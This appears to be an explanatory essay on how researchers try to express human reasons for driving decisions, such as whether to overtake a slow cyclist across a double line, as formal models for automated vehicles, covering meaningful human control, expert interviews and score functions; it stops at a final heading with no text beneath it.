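# Expressing the reasons behind human driving decisions as formal models for automated vehicles

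## What a reason for a driving decision is, and what a formal model of one would have to do

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Most engineering research on these vehicles is about locating other road users and steering without hitting them, but a smaller body of work is about the reasons people drive as they do. A human driver slows down for a child near the kerb, stops at an empty junction because the law requires it, lets another car merge out of courtesy, and takes a tight gap because she is late. Engineers and philosophers have tried to write considerations like these as formal models, meaning formulas, rules or fitted statistical models that a computer can apply while the vehicle is moving. This is difficult partly for the technical reason that they must decide which formula to use, and partly for the philosophical reason that it is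 not obvious the result is still a reason.

### The car behind the cyclist

A research group at Delft University of Technology has based several studies on an everyday case from a real drive. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that a human driver has to supervise, comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Double solid yellow lines separate the lanes, so overtaking is illegal. The Tesla stays behind the cyclist, and a human driver overtakes. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) says in one passage that a human driver intervenes after a few seconds, and in another that a driver ahead of the Tesla passes the cyclist illegally. The researchers simulated a rural road seven metres wide, with a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, a speed limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. Travelling a kilometre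 behind the cyclist would take twelve minutes, compared with two minutes at the speed limit.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, put the case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. The experts mostly cited the traffic rule and the risk of a collision as reasons for staying behind the cyclist. They gave more reasons for overtaking, including the lost time, the cyclist's stress at having a car close behind her, the frustration of drivers queuing behind, the workload of a person who must supervise a slow-moving car, smoother traffic with lower emissions, and the worry that the public will not accept a vehicle that behaves so oddly. One expert added that in the United Kingdom a driver may overtake a cyclist who is travelling below 10 mph, so the law does not support staying behind everywhere.

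Experts cited safety both for and against staying behind. Some thought that staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre, while others thought that a car holding up traffic creates risks of its own. "Safety" here is therefore a label for several facts rather than a single reason. These facts, such as the clear view of the opposite lane or the van tailgating the Tesla, favour different decisions. A model with one "safety" variable merges them before weighing them.

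### Justifying, moving, explaining

Philosophers use the word "reason" in more than one sense. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person acts on. An explanatory reason is any fact that helps explain why she acted, even one she never thought of.

Suppose a driver behind the cyclist loses patience and pulls out to overtake. The road ahead is clear, she leaves plenty of room, and the cyclist, who was uncomfortable with her behind, is relieved. Suppose these facts together justify crossing the line. (Not everyone would agree. In the Delft interviews, only the one legal expert said outright that the vehicle should stay behind.) Then she did the right thing, but not for the reasons that made it right. She overtook because she could not stand driving so slowly. The clear road, the wide gap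 and the cyclist's discomfort were the normative reasons, and she may not have considered them. She had slept four hours the night before, which may help to explain why she lost patience so early, but it does not count in favour of overtaking and she did not act on it.

In other cases too, a reason in one sense is not a reason in another. A driver who pulls out because he believes the lane is empty, when a bend is hiding a motorcycle, has a motivating reason, but his belief is false. The cyclist's discomfort counts in favour of passing her, or of dropping back to a longer distance, even if no driver has noticed it.

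An impatient driver and a considerate one can make the same manoeuvre, which is a problem for modellers because a roadside camera records the same positions and speeds for both. In their interview study, Suryana and colleagues state that they mean normative reasons, facts that justify an action, rather than motivational ones. This choice makes data harder to collect, because justification is harder to record than conduct.

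### What the software minimises

Automated driving software works on trajectories. A trajectory is a planned sequence of vehicle positions and speeds over the next seconds, and in their study of alignment Suryana and colleagues write it as a list of states,

$$T = \{s_0, s_1, \dots, s_p\},$$

where $s_l$ holds the vehicle's position, orientation and speed at time $l \cdot \Delta t$. With a time step $\Delta t$ of a tenth of a second, five seconds of driving make a list of 51 states. The planner is the software that generates trajectories and chooses among them. To choose, it needs a number for how bad each candidate is, and the formula that supplies this number is the cost function. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest cost.

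Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, give a concrete example. Their planner joins short precomputed manoeuvres into a branching graph of possible paths, and a search algorithm called A* finds the path that minimises

$$J_{\text{path}} = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{clearance}} + w_4 J_{\text{rule}}.$$

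The terms penalise long paths, jerky paths, closeness to obstacles, and the use of areas that the traffic rules prohibit. Each $w$ is a weight that sets how much its term counts relative to the others. A separate program, the controller, then steers and brakes so that the vehicle follows the chosen path. It minimises its own cost, which consists mainly of deviations from the path, control effort and abrupt changes in that effort.

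In the cyclist case, the planner's formula favours staying in lane because that path is shorter and smoother and breaks no rule, but it also favours swinging out because that keeps the car further from the cyclist. The result depends on how heavily clearance is weighted against the other terms. This is hardly a statement of the reasons for and against overtaking. No term measures time, so the formula omits the delay, which most drivers would mention first. It also omits the cyclist's unease at having a car behind her. The clearance term treats a cyclist and a parked van alike, as obstacles. Smoothness might matter because it keeps the passenger from feeling sick, or only because the controller cannot follow a jagged path, and the formula would look the same in both cases.

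An engineer could repair the omission by adding a term for delay, but the weights are a deeper problem. If the engineer lowers $w_4$ until the simulated car overtakes, nothing in the formula shows why the line matters less on this road, or whether it would still matter less with a school round the corner. A person who gives a reason can usually answer such questions. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) is a doctoral dissertation that brings the Delft studies together. Suryana concludes from the expert interviews that human reasons do not function as "isolated cost terms", because the behaviour people expect from a given reason varies with the context.

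The supervision framework of Suryana and colleagues therefore keeps costs and reasons separate. The planner still minimises its cost, while a separate layer computes a score from 0 to 1 for each stakeholder, that is, each person or body whose reasons the model represents (here the driver, the cyclist and the road policymaker). When a score falls below a set threshold, the layer triggers a new plan. A score is also a number, but unlike $w_3$ it represents a particular stakeholder's reasons, so one can ask cyclists whether the score for "the cyclist" matches what they care about.

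### Meaningful human control

The Delft group's reason for wanting more than a well-tuned cost function comes from a theory of responsibility. "Meaningful human control" began in the debate on autonomous weapons as the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support before anyone had a detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, meant to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons.

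They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism behind the action (the decision process that led to it) be moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, she would recognize a strong reason to do otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help may accept that she ought to go out and still be unable to. Her mechanism fails the requirement, which is why people excuse her. Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally as a result. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so she cannot afterwards blame the coin.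 By contrast, someone acting under brainwashing has not made the mechanism her own, however responsive to reasons it may be.

Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with the individual mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their idea to mechanisms that include machines. They argue that when a person acts through an automated system, the system is part of the mechanism that produces the action, and one can ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it.

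Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, however much software stands between them and the outcome. It must also respond to the relevant facts in the world, since a system that mistakes its surroundings cannot act on anyone's reasons about them. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have varied with the truth, so that the person would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

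The car behind the cyclist could fail in the same way. Suppose its software follows every slow object at a fixed distance, whatever the road markings. On this road it does exactly what the policymaker wants, but only by coincidence, because it would stay behind the bicycle even if the lines were broken instead of solid. Testing whether a vehicle tracks the reason behind the line means checking what it would do if the line were different, and what it would do if the line stayed and something more important changed.

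Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her to account for it. She need not be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he could make them when he started drinking. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the system's limits but think the users are responsible, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody meets the condition. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

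The theory leaves a good deal open. Tracking does not fix whose reasons count: those of a designer or a legislator may do as well as those of the person in the car. A system can also be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon and it does what she wants. And there is an awkward point about the cyclist. In a short discussion of automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that such a system should be able to comply with all the traffic rules always, and with some unwritten conventions sometimes. By that standard the Tesla was doing fairly well. The Delft engineers present the same behaviour as out of line with human reasons. Both readings use the tracking condition, and the condition cannot decide between them, because it refers to the "relevant" reasons and people disagree about which those are. (Philosophers also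 dispute whether tracking concerns normative or motivating reasons.)

### From tracking to formulas

Tracking nevertheless created the demand for formal models of reasons. In engineering, control ordinarily means causing the vehicle's movements, as a driver does by turning the wheel. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) instead bases control on how far a system's behaviour aligns with people's reasons and can vary with them, so people who never touch the vehicle can be among its controllers. A human driver can act on her own reasons, but the official who ordered the double line and the cyclist are not driving the car. Their reasons can shape its trajectory only if somebody builds them into the system in some form. Because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that a system be responsive "demonstrably and verifiably",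 that form must also let an inspector check which facts should change the system's behaviour, and how.

Suryana finds that philosophical work on meaningful human control mostly sorted reasons into categories or proposed abstract frameworks, and did not produce models that could run in a simulation or control a vehicle. One of his research questions is how to represent human reasons computationally or mathematically.

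A vehicle can also meet the demand without a formula inside it. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which take in images and text, answer in text, and offer no explicit decision steps to inspect. It compares a model's decision about the cyclist with and without human reasons in the model's instructions, and varies the scene to see whether the decision changes. It tests decisions because a model's stated explanation may be a rationalisation. Even this test requires someone to specify the reasons, if only in words, and the decision they ought to favour.

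These points give a rough specification. A formal model of a reason has to identify a fact, the stakeholder whose reason it is, and the action that the fact favours. Its output has to change when that fact changes, not only when something that usually accompanies the fact changes. It has to combine with other reasons in an orderly way, since the cyclist case has at least half a dozen. Tracing also requires that a person can understand the model well enough to answer for what it does. A weighted sum of path length and smoothness meets very little of this specification.

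### Predicting, scoring, justifying

How much of that specification matters depends on what the model is for. A model of drivers' reasons may be meant to predict what drivers do, to score what a vehicle does, or to represent what justifies it. Whether reasons can be expressed as formal models may depend on which of these purposes the model serves.

A model meant for prediction succeeds when drivers behave as it forecasts, so it should include impatience, and lack of sleep too if that could be measured. Suryana criticises much of this work, including models that imitate recorded driving and models that infer from it what drivers seem to be optimising, arguing that it reproduces driving that looks reasonable without capturing what makes it reasonable. Imitation can also copy human errors. This is a serious objection to using such a model to decide how a vehicle should drive, but not to using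 it only to predict whether the driver behind is about to pull out.

The expert interviews show how much prediction and justification can differ, even within one conversation. Some experts distinguished what the vehicle *will* do from what it *should* do. They often based their predictions on private motives such as getting to work on time, and several expected the human driver to take over and overtake for that reason. Suryana and colleagues report that when the experts discussed what should happen, they emphasized shared concerns such as road safety and the environment.

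A model that scores trajectories has to meet a different standard. In the alignment framework of Suryana and colleagues, existing planners generate the trajectories, which are then rated by how well they satisfy each stakeholder's reasons. The score function is right if it agrees with what the stakeholder would say on reflection, and the researchers admit that they assume this agreement and have not tested it. They give the example of traffic rules, where they model compliance as a matter of degree. The score falls gradually as the car moves further into the opposite lane, whereas a police officer might say that the car either has or hasn't crossed the line. They also say that a high score for an illegal overtake does not mean they endorse it. They use the score to show a conflict between stakeholders, and they leave open what the law should permit.

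An overtaking manoeuvre could be unjustified even if every driver would make it and every stakeholder were content with it, for example because of a concealed junction that none of them knew about. Impatience is a good test case. In the supervision framework, Suryana and colleagues describe the driver's reason as a motivation to arrive quickly and model it as perceived impatience, which grows with the time the car spends close behind the cyclist. This is plausible as a prediction of when drivers will pull out. It is also reasonable as a score, since the score is meant to register the driver's dissatisfaction. But annoyance does not seem to count in favour of crossing a double line, although the lost time that caused it may. The same curve could therefore work as a forecast and as a measure of satisfaction but fail as a justification. Forecasts can at least be checked against recorded driving.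 There is no comparable body of data for justifications, and the people who would have to judge them disagree about the cyclist case.

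## Whose reasons count, and how researchers collect them

A formal model of driving reasons starts from a finite list of stakeholders and a finite list of reasons for each. This is a large assumption, and it is easy to miss because modellers make it before they write any formulas.

In the cyclist example, neither list has an obvious end. The driver, the cyclist and the official who ordered the double line all have reasons, and so do the drivers queuing behind, the motorcyclist who might come the other way, and the people who live along the road and breathe the exhaust. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, allow that the reasons a system tracks may be subjective and specific to one person, or general enough to reflect a society's values. This excludes very few reasons, so modellers need a way to sort them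 and a way to find out what they are. The Delft group sorts reasons with a scale from the philosophy of action and has collected them by interviewing experts.

### The proximity scale

In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels, each constraining the one below it. At the strategic level a driver plans a destination and route, at the tactical level she chooses manoeuvres such as overtaking, and at the operational level she steers and brakes from moment to moment.

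In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) find Michon's levels too weak as an account of control, because a person could count as controlling a car just because it carries out her general plan, even if she has no idea how it does so. They extend the levels using the philosophy of intention. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight. Michael Bratman showed how intentions for later form parts of plans that coordinate what a person does now, and Alfred Mele called such intentions distal. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, since they structure people's intentions much as plans do. A single action can have many such explanations. For example, a car leaves the motorway because its driver wants to turn right, because she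 is going home, and because she wants an early night before work.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place all these reasons on one continuous scale. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to the vehicle's behaviour, while distal reasons are more complex and affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. The scale depends on this order rather than on the number of seconds, so a steering command to a rover on Mars is still a proximal reason even though the rover may respond fourteen minutes late. Stakeholders are typically at different points on the scale, with the driver near the proximal end and the government, which acts through laws, near the distal end.

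Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. The car was responsive to the driver's proximal intentions, and would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car was not built to serve that intention once he had stopped paying attention. They conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the vehicle respond better to people's plans.

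They do not discuss the cyclist, but by their criteria the reasons in her case fall at every level of the scale. Braking when she wobbles and leaving her a wide gap are operational. The tactical reasons concern the manoeuvre: the opposite lane is clear now, she dislikes having a car behind her, the drivers behind want to get through, and a person supervising a crawling car has to work harder. The passenger's wish to be at work on time is strategic. The traffic rule, lower emissions and public acceptance of automated vehicles are norms and values, which lie beyond Michon's three levels. The risk of a collision belongs at several levels, because it is a reason to brake now, a reason not to pull out, and the purpose of the double line.

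Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a decision procedure in which the vehicle responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, John, tired after a late day at work, tries to drive past an accident. His car disables the controls, pulls over and instructs him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. Behind the cyclist, the same procedure would keep the car in its lane at a safe distance, because the passenger's wish to overtake conflicts with the traffic rule. Designers who cared more about individual freedom could write a different procedure.

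This gives a clear answer only when a single norm is involved. Protecting vulnerable people is also a norm, and if the cyclist would be better off with the car in front of her, two distal reasons conflict and the scale does not determine which prevails. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the choice of which reasons to track a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

Another difficulty is that the scale fits motivating reasons best, because it comes from a theory about explaining what people do. If nobody has noticed the cyclist's discomfort, it is unclear how close that discomfort is to the car's behaviour until somebody forms an intention because of it.

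### Interviewing eighteen experts

Suryana and his colleagues collected reasons by interviewing people who work on automated vehicles. They invited 35 people, first from their own professional networks and then from the recommendations of the first interviewees, and 18 agreed. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, in fields that included motion planning, safety validation, ethics, traffic psychology and law. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel.

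The interviews took place online and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer read the questions aloud and explained them only on request. The first questions were general and covered what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan. The experts saw a video of the cyclist case only after these questions.

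The researchers split the general answers into statements and separated the behaviour an expert wanted from the reason for it. For example, slowing down near pedestrians is a behaviour, and protecting them is the reason. They recorded whose reason it was and assigned it to one or more of four levels, which were Michon's three and an added one for norms and values. Suryana calls the added level "normative", but normative reasons can occur at any of the four. When an expert recommended something without saying why, the coders inferred the reason from the context.

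The coders often disagreed about the levels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suryana reports a kappa of 0.77 between one pair of coders for norms and values, and 0.62 between another pair for the tactical level. Kappa was only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level. The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed. Kappa tends to be low for rarely used labels, and the experts gave few operational reasons, so the lowest values may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, researchers who knew the theory well could hardly agree on which reasons were strategic, although Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted an objective frame of reference.

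The definitions may be part of the problem. Suryana says the study is about normative reasons but defines the strategic, tactical and operational levels in terms of "motivations or intentions". A coder therefore has to decide whether to classify what would justify the behaviour or what somebody wants.

### Thirteen categories

The analysis produced thirteen categories of reasons. The last column below shows how many experts mentioned each category in their answers to the general questions, according to Suryana.

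| Category | What it covers | Levels | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obeying traffic laws and signals | Norms, tactical, operational | 6 |
| Social appropriateness | Driving that others find courteous and unthreatening | Norms, tactical | 5 |
| Environmental impact | Lower emissions and steadier traffic | Norms, strategic | 1 |
| Fairness | Equal protection regardless of wealth, and care for vulnerable people | Norms, strategic, tactical | 6 |
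| Efficiency | Timely travel without needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical | 3 |
| Acceptance | Behaviour that keeps people willing to use the technology | Strategic, tactical | 1 |
| Cultural adaptation | Local customs, such as who yields to whom | Norms, strategic, tactical | 2 |
| Safety | Avoiding collisions and leaving margins for error | All four | 8 |
| Interaction management | Reading others' intentions and signalling one's own | Norms, strategic, tactical | 9 |
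| Comfort | A ride that passengers do not feel they must interrupt | Strategic, tactical | 4 |
| Continuous control | Constant monitoring of the surroundings | Operational | 1 |
| Control transition | Enough warning before the driver takes over | Operational | 1 |
| Vigilance and readiness | Not depending on a driver to stay alert | Operational | 1 |

Some of these are hardly reasons. Continuous monitoring, for example, is something a vehicle should do, presumably for safety. Others are reasons, but their content varies by place. One expert said that Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to crossing, whereas the same behaviour could look immoral in California.

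The Delft group later used the categories in instructions to a vision-language model, so it matters that some have little evidence behind them. Five of the thirteen each come from a single expert. If the one traffic psychologist had declined the invitation, as 17 other people did, the list would have no categories for continuous control or vigilance. Suryana reports that no new category appeared after the fourteenth interview. This suggests that similar experts would have added little, but it does not show what different people would have added.

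### What the experts judged

The scene in the questionnaire differs from the one in the Delft simulations. A passenger is commuting to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the vehicle keeps its current speed. The cyclist is travelling at half that speed, so following the cyclist all the way would double the remaining journey to 40 minutes. The road has solid double yellow lines, described as being there for safety. No safe passing zone is visible from the vehicle, but the opposite lane is empty at that moment.

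Experts could imagine different roads from the same description. "No safe passing zone" might mean that passing is illegal everywhere ahead, or that the driver can't see far enough ahead to pass safely. An expert who read it the second way was judging a much more dangerous manoeuvre. The description also doesn't mention a queue behind the vehicle, yet several experts based their arguments on the frustration of following drivers or the disruption of traffic.

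The researchers asked the experts what the people in the scene would do and why. They deliberately did not ask what the vehicle should do, so any recommendations were unprompted. Suryana names six experts who said that the vehicle should overtake and one, the legal expert, who said that it should stay behind. Elsewhere he names three more who thought that crossing the line could be justified. The share in favour of overtaking is a third if only the first six are counted, or a half if these three are included. Many of the others did not say either way. The dissertation also describes one of the six as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle.

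Those who accepted or expected overtaking said the opposite lane had to be clear, the cyclist had to have enough room, and nobody could be put at risk. Five experts expected the human driver to take control and overtake the cyclist.

A later question was more direct. It described the passenger as wanting to reach the office on time, the cyclist as wanting a safe distance from the car, and the policymaker as wanting everyone to stay in lane for safety, and it asked whose intention mattered most. Seventeen experts answered:

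| Stakeholder | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The eighteenth refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter, not preferences between people. Most of those who put the cyclist first cited her vulnerability. The passenger came low because the car protects him and because being late matters less than being hurt. (A ranking does not say how much more one stakeholder counts than another, which is a question about weights.)

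The ranking fits poorly with the recommendations to overtake. The full questionnaire, which Suryana and colleagues include in their preprint, then describes three options. The car can stay behind, which respects the cyclist's need for distance and the road rules but ignores the passenger. It can squeeze past within its own lane, which ignores the cyclist. Or it can use the opposite lane, which serves the passenger and the cyclist but ignores the rules. Someone who accepts these descriptions and ranks the cyclist first and the passenger last should want the car to stay behind.

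The experts who favoured overtaking could reply that the descriptions are wrong. Three of them said that a car close behind makes a cyclist uncomfortable or stressed. If so, staying behind may not serve her at all. The disagreement then depends heavily on whether the cyclist would rather have the car stay a decent distance behind her or pass. The experts also ranked the three options, which would have been the best evidence of what they wanted the car to do, but Suryana's analysis of the cyclist case stops at the question before the ranking.

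### From answers to principles

Suryana derives three principles from the interviews. First, the safety of the most vulnerable road users comes before the interests of better protected ones. Second, a vehicle should obey the law by default, but it may depart from the law when strict compliance would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests. Any departure must stay within careful limits and fully maintain safety. Third, a departure must serve the public good, not only the convenience of the people in the vehicle.

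The preprint was more permissive. In it, Suryana and colleagues proposed that safety always comes first, that vehicles should act pragmatically where strict compliance would get in the way of values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, and that lawful driving is the default, with exceptions for higher-priority values. Under that version, the car could cross the line to save its passenger twenty minutes as long as crossing was safe, whereas the dissertation's version allows this only if someone outside the car also benefits. Both versions rest on the same interviews, although the dissertation also uses the ranking. The principles are the researchers' interpretation of the interview answers, which left room for two policies that differ in the case under study.

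Both versions also require safety to be "fully maintained", but every overtaking manoeuvre carries some risk. One of the experts had remarked more generally that a vehicle that put zero risk first might never move. An engineer would need to know how much added risk still counts as safe, and the principles give no threshold.

### What experts can speak for

Experts are a sensible group to start with because they know what current vehicles can detect, how drivers behave when they supervise automation, and what the law requires. An engineer who works alone on a list of cost terms usually leaves no record of the reasons for including each one.

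But the cyclist's reasons carry the most weight in the ranking, and the study obtained them indirectly, from experts. In its questionnaire, the experts imagined that they were the cyclist and rated, from 0 to 100 at seven moments of an overtake, how far the vehicle considered her wish to feel safe while riding. These ratings are predictions of what cyclists would say, though some of the Dutch experts presumably cycle to work. Researchers could check them by asking a varied group of cyclists, including nervous and elderly riders. Suryana recommends widening the group of participants to include regulators, insurers and urban planners, among others, and warns that the current group reflects mainly Western norms. His examples do not include cyclists, who seem the most urgent addition.

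The public has a different claim to be heard, because its members share the road with these vehicles and live under the traffic law that the vehicles would be breaking. An expert may know better how dangerous it is to cross the line, but this does not entitle her to accept the danger on the public's behalf. Researchers could survey people on whether they accept it, but would have to specify the view ahead, the traffic behind and whether respondents should imagine themselves in the car or on the bicycle. Even then, a majority in favour would not show that the manoeuvre is justified.

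The same caution applies to a majority of experts. Agreement among informed people is some evidence that a consideration counts in favour of an action, especially if they reached their views independently. These experts were only partly independent, because they came from connected professional circles and the invitation told them that the study was about trade-offs in overtaking. Their expertise also bears more on some steps of the argument than on others. A traffic psychologist can say with authority that following slowly for a long time tires a driver, but is not an expert on whether that tiredness is a good enough reason to break the law. The number of experts who mention a reason also does not measure its strength. Only the legal expert said that the vehicle should stay behind, but one lawyer's opinion about what the law requires may be worth more than several engineers'.

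Reasons that nobody mentions are a harder problem because they don't appear in the data. Suryana says that the thirteen categories are not exhaustive, and that an empty cell in the dissertation's table means only that no expert raised the point. But in a vehicle running a model built from that table, a missing reason has the same effect as a reason given no weight.

One reason that may be missing is scale. A manufacturer whose software crosses the line is setting a policy for every vehicle it sells, rather than making a single exception as a human driver would, and other drivers may come to treat the line as optional. Suryana notes when introducing the study that designers must settle such trade-offs for all vehicles at once, but none of the thirteen categories covers this.

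Reasons can also be left out after someone has mentioned them. Several experts wanted the vehicle to overtake for the benefit of the drivers queuing behind it, and the principle about the public good seems to depend on people like them. But the ranking included only the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker, and the Delft supervision framework likewise computes scores for only a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. Because the drivers in the queue have no score, the queue cannot by itself trigger a new plan, however long it grows.

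## A single reason as a score function

After choosing three stakeholders and a reason for each, a modeller must put those reasons in a form that a computer can calculate while the car is moving. *A Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses formulas called score functions to produce the scores from 0 to 1. Suryana reprints the paper, which was presented at a robotics conference, in the third chapter of his dissertation.

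The modeller chooses a measurable proxy for the reason, such as distance or waiting time, and sets a threshold for it. The stakeholder counts as fully satisfied while the proxy stays on the acceptable side of the threshold, and the score falls exponentially beyond it. The cut-off that triggers a new plan is 0.7 for every stakeholder.

### Three reasons as curves

The policymaker's reason is road safety. The researchers assume that she pursues it through the traffic rules, which on this road means keeping cars in their lane. The proxy is $d_{\text{veh}}$, the car's sideways distance from the centre line, which is positive on the car's own side and negative on the other:

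$$R_{\text{policymaker}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_{\text{veh}} > 0 \\ e^{k_1 d_{\text{veh}}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $k_1$ determines how fast the score falls. The researchers set it and its counterparts in the other formulas to 0.2, so a car one metre over the line scores 0.82.

The driver's reason is to arrive as fast as possible. The proxy is $t_{\text{behind}}$, the total time that the car has spent within 12 m of the cyclist, and the driver tolerates ten seconds of this. With $d$ for the distance between the car and the cyclist,

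$$R_{\text{driver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{\text{behind}} < 10 \text{ s or } d > 12 \text{ m} \\ e^{-k_4 (t_{\text{behind}} - 10)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

After fifteen seconds of close following the score is 0.37, and it halves every three and a half seconds.

The cyclist's reason is to travel safely and comfortably, and her score has a part for each. The safety part depends on the distance $d$, with a threshold of 8 m. The comfort part depends on $t_{\text{close}}$, the total time that the car has spent within those 8 m, of which she tolerates five seconds:

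$$R_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d > 8 \text{ m} \\ e^{-k_2 (8 - d)} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{comfort}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{\text{close}} < 5 \text{ s or } d > 8 \text{ m} \\ e^{-k_3 (t_{\text{close}} - 5)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cyclist's score is the product of the two parts. Since $k_2$ and $k_3$ are both 0.2, a metre too close lowers the score exactly as much as a second too long. Nobody argues for this equivalence, which is a side effect of using the same number for a rate per metre and a rate per second.

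The safety formula above has a different sign from the one in the paper. Suryana and colleagues print it as

$$R_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1}{e^{k_2 (d - 8)}} \quad \text{for } d \le 8 \text{ m},$$

which gives scores above 1 whenever the car is closer than 8 m. At 3 m the score would be 2.7, and at the moment of contact it would be almost 5, so a tailgating car would satisfy the cyclist better than a distant one. Chapter 3 of the dissertation repeats the error. In chapter 4, where Suryana uses the same score to rate whole trajectories, the sign is the other way round and the score stays at or below 1. This must be the intended version, because the framework defines every score as lying between 0 and 1. The researchers also report that scores dip when the car passes close to the cyclist, which suggests a misprint and not a fault in the simulation, though it does not settle the matter.

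They justify the exponential shape by saying it is easy to compute. They also cite a 1992 finding by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones, which they take to imply that perceived risk shifts rapidly once a threshold is crossed. This second argument is weak because Tversky and Kahneman studied choices between gambles, whereas seconds behind a bicycle and metres over a line are not probabilities. Even if the finding applied, it would not justify choosing an exponential over the many other curves that fall rapidly.

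### What sets off a new plan

At every time step, the supervision layer calculates the scores from the vehicle's current state, and the vehicle replans if any score is below 0.7. Since $e^{-0.2x} = 0.7$ at $x = 1.78$, a proxy can overshoot its threshold by 1.78 metres or seconds before the vehicle replans.

| Score | Proxy | Threshold | Score reaches 0.7 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Distance over the centre line | 0 m | 1.8 m |
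| Cyclist, safety part | Distance between car and cyclist | 8 m | 6.2 m |
| Cyclist, comfort part | Time with the car within 8 m | 5 s | 6.8 s |
| Driver | Time within 12 m of the cyclist | 10 s | 11.8 s |

(The cyclist's two parts multiply, so a car that is both too close and there for too long reaches 0.7 sooner than either row suggests.)

For the driver and the policymaker, the last column could replace the formulas for determining when to trigger replanning. A straight line that reached 0.7 at the same points would trigger it at the same moments. The shape of the curve matters only when somebody reads the scores as degrees of satisfaction or adds them up across stakeholders.

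Using 0.7 as the cut-off for everyone also treats being 1.8 m over the line and spending 11.8 seconds behind the cyclist as equally serious. The general framework allows a separate cut-off for each stakeholder, and choosing them separately would avoid any comparison between stakeholders. The researchers assume a common scale by using one cut-off and one constant for all stakeholders, but they give no evidence that a driver at 0.7 and a policymaker at 0.7 have equally strong complaints.

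When a score falls too low, the planner searches for a new path. Normally it weights the traffic-rule cost so heavily that it treats forbidden areas much like obstacles and finds no path through them. During replanning it can temporarily lower that cost, so that paths through the opposite lane become candidates. The car then follows the path with the lowest total cost, regardless of the scores. The planner doesn't compare the driver's gain with the policymaker's loss, or score the new path before passing it to the controller. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger "does not resolve value conflicts" and leave the choice between alternatives to future work.

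The paper describes only one response, which is to lower the planner's penalty for entering forbidden areas. This suits an impatient driver. But the policymaker's score can also trigger a new plan when the car is too far into the opposite lane. If the planner then lowered the penalty for that lane further, it would make the violation she objects to easier. An engineer could program a different response for each stakeholder, but would first have to decide what the planner should do about each complaint.

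### The two simulated runs

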